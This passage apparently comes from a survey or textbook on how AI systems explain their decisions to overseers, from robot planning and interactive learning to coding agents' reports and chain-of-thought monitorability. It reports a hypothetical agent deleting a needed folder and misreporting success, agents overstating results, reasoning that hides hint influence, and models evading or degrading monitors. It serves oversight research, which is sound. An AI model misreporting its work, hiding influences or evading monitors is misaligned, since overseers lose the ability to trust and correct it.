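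A model here consists of the current state of the world, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action costs, requires and changes. *M*ᴿ is the robot's model, and *M*ᴴ is what the person takes that model to be. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π according to model *M* (infinite if the plan would fail), and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot has chosen the best plan in its own model, so

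*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ)

The plan needs explaining if the person can see a cheaper one:

*C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ)

An explanation *E* is a set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a new model *M*′. It is complete if the robot's plan π is also optimal in the person's corrected model, *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′). Every correction must agree with the robot's model, so the robot may only add facts that its model contains or remove facts that its model lacks. The smallest set that meets these conditions is a minimally complete explanation.

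In the corridor example, taking corridor A uses 5 units and taking corridor B uses 9. The robot takes B because A is blocked. The commander's map differs from the robot's in three ways: it omits the blockage, shows an open upstairs storeroom door as shut, and puts a fire hose on the wrong wall. To her, the robot seems to be wasting 4 units.

| Correction | Cost of A in her model | Cost of B in her model | Best plan |
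|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | A |
| The storeroom door is open | 5 | 9 | A |
| The hose is on the other wall | 5 | 9 | A |
| Corridor A is blocked | Infinite | 9 | B |

One correction is enough, so the robot reports the blockage and leaves out the door and the hose. Sending all three corrections would also work and require no search, but after an earthquake the full list could be very long. A message with only the corrections that concern actions in the plan would be short but useless here, because the plan doesn't go through A.

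To find the smallest set of corrections, the program starts from the person's model, makes one correction at a time, and works out the best plan in each corrected model until the robot's plan is the best. Three differences give eight possible sets of corrections, and each further difference doubles the number.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and one correction ("moving requires a tucked arm") makes the plan look right. Suppose she later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. The same plan now seems to lack a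 step for lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever else she learns about how the robot's model differs from hers, but giving one usually means telling her more.

There may also be several smallest explanations. If rubble blocks corridor A at both ends, either blockage alone would justify taking B, but a commander with a crew near the far end would much rather hear about the blockage there. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

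The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model, which in practice it would have to learn, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. It also treats the robot's model as correct, so the robot may report rubble that isn't there. Even then, the explanation reveals the premise behind the decision, and a commander whose crew has just walked out through A can spot the error. Chakraborti and colleagues expect that she might then correct the robot, but their algorithm computes only the corrections to her model. With the contrastive questions of Krarup and colleagues, the person instead adds constraints to the planner's problem.

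### Explaining a surprising plan or choosing an expected one

The robot can also avoid surprising the commander by choosing an explicable plan, which is one that it can carry out and that is the best, or close to the best, in the commander's model. Such a plan may take more time or energy than the one the robot would otherwise choose. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that combines the two approaches by choosing a plan and an explanation together.

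One demonstration used a robot in a damaged building. The commander expects the robot to use a passage that is now blocked, and doesn't know that a collapsed wall has opened another way through. The robot can take the new route, which takes the least work, and correct her on three points. Or it can clear rubble from a corridor closer to the route she expects, which takes more work but requires only one correction.

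To decide, the planner considers plans that the robot can carry out and that are the best in the person's corrected model, and minimises

|*E*| + α × [*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) − *C*\*(*M*ᴿ)]

The first term is the number of corrections. The second is how much worse the plan is than the robot's best plan, multiplied by a weight α that the designer sets. When α is zero, the robot picks whichever plan needs the least explaining, however bad that plan is. When α is large, it picks its best plan and explains as much as necessary.

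In their rescue problems, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, intermediate plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. If these averages described three plans for one task, the totals would be as follows:

| Plan | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| Intermediate | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4 |
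| Fully explicable | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total in each column. At α = 0.3, for example, it chooses the intermediate plan (1.9) over the robot's own best plan (2.5).

The formula penalizes corrections for the burden on the robot, which may have little bandwidth, for instance. It leaves out how hard they are for the person to take in and the value of what she would learn from them. If the robot digs through rubble to stay close to the expected route, the commander may never learn of an easier way through that her crew might need. The search is also slow. For one problem with a bartending robot, it took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two facts and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

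Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way themselves, in an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Participants had a correct map and a plan, and marked up a colleague's outdated map to show that the plan was right. Most of the explanations from a group of 12 listed every difference between the maps. The researchers also asked a second group of 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of that group's explanations were minimally complete. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

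In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw plans on 12 maps and judged whether each plan was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. After an explanation, they usually judged correctly, and they could generally tell when the explanation had shown only that a plan would work. But they asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but this also suggests that people can't always find the best plan themselves, although the method assumes they can.

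The results show that people can recognise a good plan after an explanation, but the experiment did not test whether they would catch a bad one, which is the case that matters most for oversight. Participants were warned that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, but they were never shown one.

### Testing what the person has grasped

Model reconciliation assumes that a correction takes effect as soon as the robot sends it, whereas closed-loop teaching checks whether the person has understood. The system in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) shows a person how a robot behaves, tests her, and uses her answers to choose what to show next.

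Their main example is a delivery robot whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Each action costs 1, crossing mud costs 3, and recharging earns 3.5. The person knows which features count but has to infer the weights from examples. A lesson on mud might go like this:

1. The robot makes a detour of two extra actions to avoid mud. The person can infer that mud costs at least as much as two actions.
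2. On another map, avoiding the mud would take four extra actions, and the robot drives through it. So mud costs no more than four.
3. The system shows a new map and asks her to predict the route.
4. If she is right, the next lesson begins. If she is wrong, the system shows her the correct route next to her own, followed by a simpler demonstration of the point she missed and another test.
5. If she fails that test too, the system keeps giving her tests with feedback until she gets one right.

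Each demonstration narrows down the possible weights. If **w** is the list of weights, and μ counts how often each feature occurs along a route, then the route the robot took must be at least as good as the alternative the person had in mind:

**w** · (μ_taken − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

In step 1, the detour has one fewer mud crossing and two more actions than the direct route, so −*w*_mud + 2*w*_action ≥ 0. Since *w*_action is −1, *w*_mud can be at most −2.

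The system represents the person's possible beliefs as a set of guesses about the weights. After a demonstration, it discounts the guesses that do not fit, with larger discounts for worse fits. It also updates the guesses when the person answers a test question wrong, because the error reveals something she has not understood. It then uses the updated guesses to predict which route she would expect on a new map, and looks for a demonstration where the robot's behavior differs usefully from that expectation.

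Lee and colleagues split 204 people equally among three versions. One group saw only demonstrations, another also had tests with feedback, and the third had the full loop. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for each group. Participants then predicted the robot's routes on six new maps, and the researchers measured how much less reward each predicted route would earn than the best one. This loss averaged 0.24 with the full loop, 43% less than with demonstrations alone (0.42, p = 0.027). The group that had demonstrations and tests with feedback averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

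Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks, in which a robot had to decide whether fetching a skateboard was worth the trip. *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022) also identifies complexity, in its user studies, as a determining factor in how useful explanations are to people.

However, people in the full loop did not rate their understanding higher, even though they predicted the robot's behavior better. In the skateboard task, people given tests and feedback but no further teaching found the system less usable than those who only watched demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21 on a five-point scale). Some in the tested group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A designer relying only on these ratings would have seen no reason to build the full loop and might have removed the tests.

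In a smaller follow-up, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve the tests by asking some participants to explain their predictions in writing, and others to explain and correct a wrong route based on a common misconception. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for another test a day or so later. Both groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Of the 25 people who gave written answers, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs, as Lee and colleagues' model of the learner assumes, and they predicted the robot's behavior better than most of the others.

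### Correcting the reasons as well as the answer

A system can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose the search robot's vision system learned to recognise unsafe floors from photographs in which those floors were usually marked with yellow tape, and it came to rely on the tape. It would classify those photographs correctly, and an overseer who approved its answers would reinforce the mistake. In a newly collapsed building, where nobody has put up tape, it could classify an unsafe floor as safe, and the robot could fall through.

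In explanatory interactive learning, the person can correct the reason too. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, designed a method called CAIPI that works in rounds:

1. The system picks an example that it would learn a lot from, and predicts its label.
2. It shows the person the prediction and the parts of the example that influenced it most.
3. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted.
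4. The system makes copies of the example with the same label but with the marked parts changed at random, and retrains on them.

Only some copies of the photographs would show the tape, but all would keep the label "unsafe", so the tape would no longer help the system predict the label.

Teso and Kersting tested the fourth step on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small patch added to a corner. In the training pictures, the patch's shade indicated the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network got only 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture as a correction raised this to 82%. A program supplied these corrections and identified the misleading patch correctly every time. A person would miss some, and would tire long before correcting 70,000 pictures. *Making deep neural networks right for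 the right scientific reasons* (2020) applies the same scheme to deep networks, and there too the person isn't asked to correct the explanation when the prediction is wrong.

The person can only correct the reason the system shows her. CAIPI gets its explanations from a tool called LIME, which makes small changes to an example, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME sometimes gives different explanations for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that appeared most often. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats Teso's warning that explanations from such tools can be fragile and unfaithful. If LIME pointed to the cracks in the floor when the network was really using the tape, the commander would see nothing to correct.

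Teso and Kersting also studied how explanations affect trust. They told 17 students the rule a system was supposed to learn, then showed them three training sessions with the same examples and predictions. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations came to match the correct rule, and in the last they never did. The share of students who believed the system had learned the correct rule was 35% without explanations, 65% with explanations that came to match the rule, and 12% with explanations that never did. This is the desired effect if the explanations are faithful. But the students could not check whether they were, and unfaithful explanations that matched the rule would presumably have convinced them just as well.

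### Learning when to ask

Approvals and overrides can also teach a system how much autonomy to use. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a planner that chooses a level of autonomy together with each action. In their example there are four levels:

| Level | What the person does | What the system can learn from |
|---|---|---|
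| No autonomy | Performs the action | The result of the person's action |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback from the person |

The designer sets which levels of autonomy the system may use for each action in each situation. For a car, Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits near pedestrians and looser ones on a clear motorway. The system then keeps a running estimate of how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override, and chooses the permitted level with the lowest expected cost, including the person's time.

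Suppose asking the commander for approval carries a penalty of 3 units, having her watch carries a penalty of 1, and each override adds another 10. If the robot expects her to override it 30% of the time when it opens a door, supervised action has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it should ask first. Once the expected override rate falls to 5%, the expected penalty drops to 1.5, and the robot should open the door while she watches.

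The system must ask a person to change its limits before it tries a level of autonomy that they rule out. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. The follow-up *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) keeps the same rule, so the policy never uses a level that is not allowed. This is limited autonomy in the stronger sense, because the limits can widen only with a person's permission.

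Basich and colleagues simulated a robot delivering parcels on a campus, which had to learn which doors it could open and which crossings it could handle. On its first run, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 100th run it no longer asked for approval, and by the 150th it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach this level, all from decisions the person would have had to make anyway. The researchers also simulated the person, assuming that she answers consistently and that her standards eventually settle.

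The feedback also contains no reasons. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and that can't tell the two kinds of door apart. The person approves only the doors that push open, but her answers look random to the robot, so it will settle on a low level of autonomy, which is safe but wasteful. If she could tell it "this one opens towards you", much as a CAIPI user can mark a bad reason, an engineer might discover which feature the robot needs to detect.

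"Competence" in this scheme means the best level of autonomy given how the person responds, so it depends on what she believes about the robot. A commander who wrongly thinks the robot can't handle stairs will keep refusing to let it use them, and it will learn to leave stairs to her. Explaining what the robot can do might correct her mistake. If she approves everything without checking, the robot will learn that it can act alone in situations where it should have asked. The robot learns to predict her approval, which is a good guide to safe action only if she understands what she is approving.

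### Rewarding explanations for being liked

This becomes more dangerous if approval also shapes the explanations. Suppose a designer trains the search robot to give the explanations that commanders rate most highly or that most often lead them to say yes. Accurate and relevant explanations will often score well, but so could explanations that agree with what the commander already thinks, leave out the risks, or give a respectable reason in place of the real one. The training would reward all of these equally, so it could teach the robot to persuade her rather than inform her, even if nobody intended that.

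None of the systems in these experiments learned from ratings of its explanations, so this argument remains untested. Several results make it plausible, though. Lee and colleagues' participants predicted the robot's behavior better after the full loop but did not feel they understood it better, so training on their ratings would not have rewarded the improvement. In Narayan's pilot tests, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. The students in Teso and Kersting's study changed their minds about a system because of its explanations, even though its predictions stayed the same.

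Model reconciliation would allow deception if one rule were dropped. Its goal is to make the robot's plan look best to the person, and the rule requires every correction to the person's model to agree with the robot's own. Without that rule, a robot that had picked corridor B because of a software fault could tell the commander that A was blocked, and this false correction would make the plan look just as good as a true one would. If the robot also gained autonomy through approvals, such explanations could lead to fewer checks, giving the commander fewer chances to discover the fault.

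A designer can reduce the risk by rewarding the robot for what its explanations enable the person to do. Lee and colleagues measure how well people predict the robot's behavior on maps they have not seen, and this score is harder to raise through flattery than a rating is. Somebody other than the robot should choose the maps, because the robot could raise its score by choosing easy ones. The maps should also include cases where the robot goes wrong, so that it is not rewarded for making a bad decision look good.

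## What language-model agents say about their own decisions

Planners and learned policies usually need a separate program to put their decisions into words. An agent built around a language model writes its own explanations, and the same model that chooses its actions will answer almost any question about them fluently. It leaves four accounts of its work:

- the plan it states before it starts
- the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that the model writes before each action or answer
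- the action log, in which the software around the model records every command and its result
- the report it gives at the end, along with its answers to questions such as "why did you do that?"

These accounts can conflict. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent run commands on her computer and asks it to free 20 GB of disk space without deleting anything she needs.

| Account | What the developer would find in it |
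|---|---|
| Plan | Find the largest folders, delete temporary files, check that her programs still run |
| Reasoning text | "Temporary files only freed 6 GB. backups_old is 15 GB, and from the name nobody needs it." |
| Action log | Lists folder sizes, deletes the temporary files, deletes backups_old |
| Report | "Freed 21 GB by clearing temporary files. All your programs still run." |
| Answer to "why did you delete backups_old?" | "Nothing in it had changed for over a year." |

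The agent never ran the check it had planned, but reported a successful result. It never looked at the dates of the files either, so its answer can't be the reason it deleted the folder, even if the dates support that answer. The log is accurate but contains no reasons. The reasoning text comes closest to explaining the decision, though it may also be incomplete. Perhaps the folder's name mattered less than its size, since deleting it would bring the total to just over 20 GB.

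### Plans and action logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and final reports in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. They sorted the steps in each account into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far the agent's actions diverged from its plan:

Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

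Here |*P*| is the number of planned steps, and LCS(*P*, *L*) is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order. The result is 0 if the agent took every planned step in order and 1 if it took none. The average was 0.36 over the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps.

The measure is coarse because deleting temporary files, deleting backups and testing a program could all count as running a command. The disk-space agent could therefore score 0 despite skipping its check and deleting a folder it had never mentioned. Departing from a plan is also not necessarily a fault. An agent often has to plan before it has seen the files, and developers were no more likely to later change or remove code from agents that had strayed further from their plans. A plan shows what the agent intended at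 the start, so a developer who approves it has not approved everything the agent does afterwards.

The log is more reliable than the agent's report because the agent doesn't write it. But it shows only that a command ran, not whether it had the intended effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The agent had added the code, but the code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

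### Reports and answers

In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the final report referred on average to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most actions had to be left out. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The disk-space report, for example, attributes all 21 GB to the temporary files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't interpret this as intent to mislead. Their measure compares only the types and order of steps.

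*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents' reports leave out. The researchers asked 4,799 questions across 37 coding tasks about the state of an agent's work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. One model answered from different parts of the record, and the agents also answered questions about their own work.

| Source of the answer | Correct answers |
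|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning text | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

In one task, the agent noticed that a password change could cause a server error for some kinds of user account, but its reports did not convey this. The agent could have answered a question about the risk, but a supervisor who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask. In the 30 tasks where tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 35 points at the end.

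Human annotators attributed more than half of the gap to information that the reports mentioned too vaguely to be useful. Rewriting the reports with the full record at hand, without making them longer, raised the score by only about eight points. An overseer therefore learns much more by questioning an agent than by reading its summary, if she knows what to ask. However, Xu and colleagues kept only questions that a reader could at least partly answer from the full record. The real reason for a decision may not be in the record, so the agents' high score doesn't show that they would faithfully explain why they made a decision.

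Reports also contain false or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports with the preceding records and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". It had really done all of this work, which made the false conclusion harder to spot.

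More recent models make similar mistakes. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the model had never run the final version.

A second model can catch many of these errors if it has the log. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. When they had it check each claim against the record, guided by a list of common errors, it found 87.0%. Yang and colleagues drew on the same collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Anthropic's Claude Code was used in 82.9% of those sessions, so both studies' rates may differ for other agents.

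### Hidden influences on the reasoning text

A language model writes its reasoning one piece at a time, and each piece can affect what comes next, so the text can help produce the answer. But the model's computation takes place inside a neural network, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the question and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. When this happens, the model probably wasn't relying on all of its written reasoning.

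Later researchers turned the idea of a hidden cue into a standard test. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Ask the model open-ended questions, and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model check how many of those cases include reasoning that acknowledges the hint's influence.

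If the hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in its reasoning for 80 of them, the score is 40%. The hint probably caused the switch if the model's original answer was correct, and the model is unlikely to have reached the hinted answer by chance when the question is open-ended. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a well-known experiment of this kind by the AI developer Anthropic and gives its conclusion in the title.

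*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to compare models trained to reason at length with models that were not. When a cue influenced its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general. Unacknowledged help matters for oversight too, because a person may wrongly conclude that the model can do the task alone.

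Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary test questions. A model might argue for "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and argue for "yes" again when the question is reversed. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined to say yes before it began reasoning. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

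*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet sometimes replaced the assigned task in its reasoning with an assessment of whether the content was safe. The reasoning looked responsible, and someone who read it without the original instruction would not have noticed the substitution.

Hint tests become less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests depend on models making certain mistakes, and capable models make fewer of them. If a model never switches its answer to follow a hint, researchers learn nothing from the test about whether its reasoning is faithful.

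### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues instead asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might conclude from a short profile that a patient has heart disease and give his age as the deciding factor. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient whose profile differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

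The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they misled the predictor.

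Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The finding also held when they used the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users.

A model's explanations could help predict its behaviour partly because they contain general knowledge. Any sensible account of heart disease, for example, might help someone guess the model's next diagnosis. To test this, researchers had other models that had given the same answer write explanations for it. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

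This is the best evidence that self-explanations are worth having. It is compatible with the hint experiments because an explanation can convey the main criteria behind a decision and still omit a particular influence. However, even the most helpful explanations corrected only about a third of the predictor's errors, and 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

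In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

The disk-space agent could fail the same test. If it says it deleted backups_old because nothing in it had changed for a year, the developer would expect it to keep a folder named photos_old that she edited yesterday. If the agent actually judges by names, it will delete that folder too. But if the folders with "old" in their names on her computer are usually the ones that haven't changed in a year, her predictions from the false explanation will mostly be right until a case like this comes up. A good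 score is therefore evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof. The predictors were also models, and they predicted single yes-or-no judgements, which are much simpler than an agent's hour of work.

### Complete reasoning and sufficient reasoning

An overseer who wants to stop a bad action may not need all the reasons for it. If the disk-space agent writes "I haven't checked what's in backups_old, but I need another 14 GB", the developer knows enough to intervene, even though the agent hasn't explained how it picked that folder over the others.

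*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to rate reasoning text for legibility, meaning whether a human can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output. Leading models scored highly on both in 2025. However, high coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness. If a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes out a full derivation, a reader could reach the same answer from the text without learning about the hint.

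OpenAI's researchers took the other approach in December 2025, with a set of tests for whether reasoning text is sufficient to detect particular behaviour. This property is called monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes how the tests work. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests are of three kinds:

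- In intervention tests, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer.
- In process tests, the task can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor looks for a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

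The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Its score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases it detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

Monitors that could read an agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. For example, an agent might do poorly on a task by mistake or on purpose, and its actions may look identical in both cases. An obviously destructive action, such as deleting a large folder, may be enough on its own to raise an alarm.

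OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Even without such instructions, monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw both reasoning and actions usually scored lower too. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra, but OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

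OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it appeared to behave better. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Better behaviour makes it less likely that a monitor will have something to catch, but doesn't make the monitor better at catching it. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on its reasoning text.

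Other developers report similar difficulties. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it considers the reasoning legible and informative. These findings come mostly from the companies' own private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat them or compare models across companies.

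### Why reasoning becomes harder to read

Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning. At the same medium effort setting, it wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in three of the test settings.

The problem remained in two other tests. One used health questions and, judging by its name, examined whether a patient's opinion could sway the answer. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave medical-sounding grounds that seemed independent of that information. Astra's final answers mentioned the information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which shows that a model's answer can disclose an influence that its reasoning leaves out.

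Longer reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, but a person has to read it, and capable models increasingly don't need to write it. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer that setting to users, but the result shows that the model can now do much of its work without leaving any text to inspect.

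Wording matters as well as length. On coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called its own a way around the constraint. Astra's wording made its reasoning more ambiguous, though OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

Training can also make the text harder to follow. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model for correct answers, which does not directly encourage language that people can read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests legibility by giving a second model unfinished reasoning without the question. In one example, a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the second model should be able to work out that the answer is 54 if the reasoning is legible.

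*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can seem coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. A test that uses a strong model as the reader could therefore pass reasoning that a human overseer couldn't follow.

Developers could try to improve the reasoning by penalising a model for writing about bad intentions. Davies and Bearman warn that this pushes the model to hide such intentions without changing its behaviour. Rewarding a robot for explanations its commander likes creates the same problem, because in both cases the training rewards or penalises the text rather than the decision. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes those responses less faithful.

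A model's reasoning may become less readable even if developers don't penalise it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade Astra's reasoning to any significant degree, yet Astra's monitorability still fell.

Changes in design could have a larger effect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model is harder to inspect when it reasons in its internal numbers rather than in words, even if nothing in its training encourages concealment. Media reports linked Astra to a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

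Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the original reasoning text and to relevant details of a model's design. Companies hesitate partly because competitors could use the text to train their own models. Ordinary overseers may see very little of the reasoning text. Only 11.5% of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and the entries in a typical session of that group were about 40 characters long, which suggests they were summaries. The developer with the deleted backups might therefore never see the line about the folder's name, and would have to rely on the plan, the log and whatever the agent told her afterwards.

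## Testing whether overseers understand

A faithful explanation may not help an overseer do her job better. She may skim it, misread it, or feel reassured just because the system gave one. Asking her whether it helped isn't enough to find out, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with the delivery robot showed. Researchers therefore have to test what people understand separately from how well informed they feel.

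### What each test measures

The easiest method is to ask people how clear, useful or trustworthy they found a system. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people rate 20 statements about a route-planning agent, including "I can trust the RoboLeader system", on a scale from 1 to 7. Satisfaction ratings matter because people may stop using a system they dislike, but they can't measure understanding because the questions have no right answers.

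Tests of situation awareness do have right answers. They usually follow the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which works by freezing a simulation:

1. The researchers stop the simulation at a moment the participant can't anticipate.
2. They blank the displays, so that she can't look anything up.
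3. They ask her about the situation at that instant.
4. They compare her answers with the simulation's own record, then let it run on.

For the commander of a search robot, the questions might be these:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which floor is the robot on? |
| 2. Comprehension | Why did it turn back from the east corridor? |
| 3. Projection | Where will it be in two minutes? |

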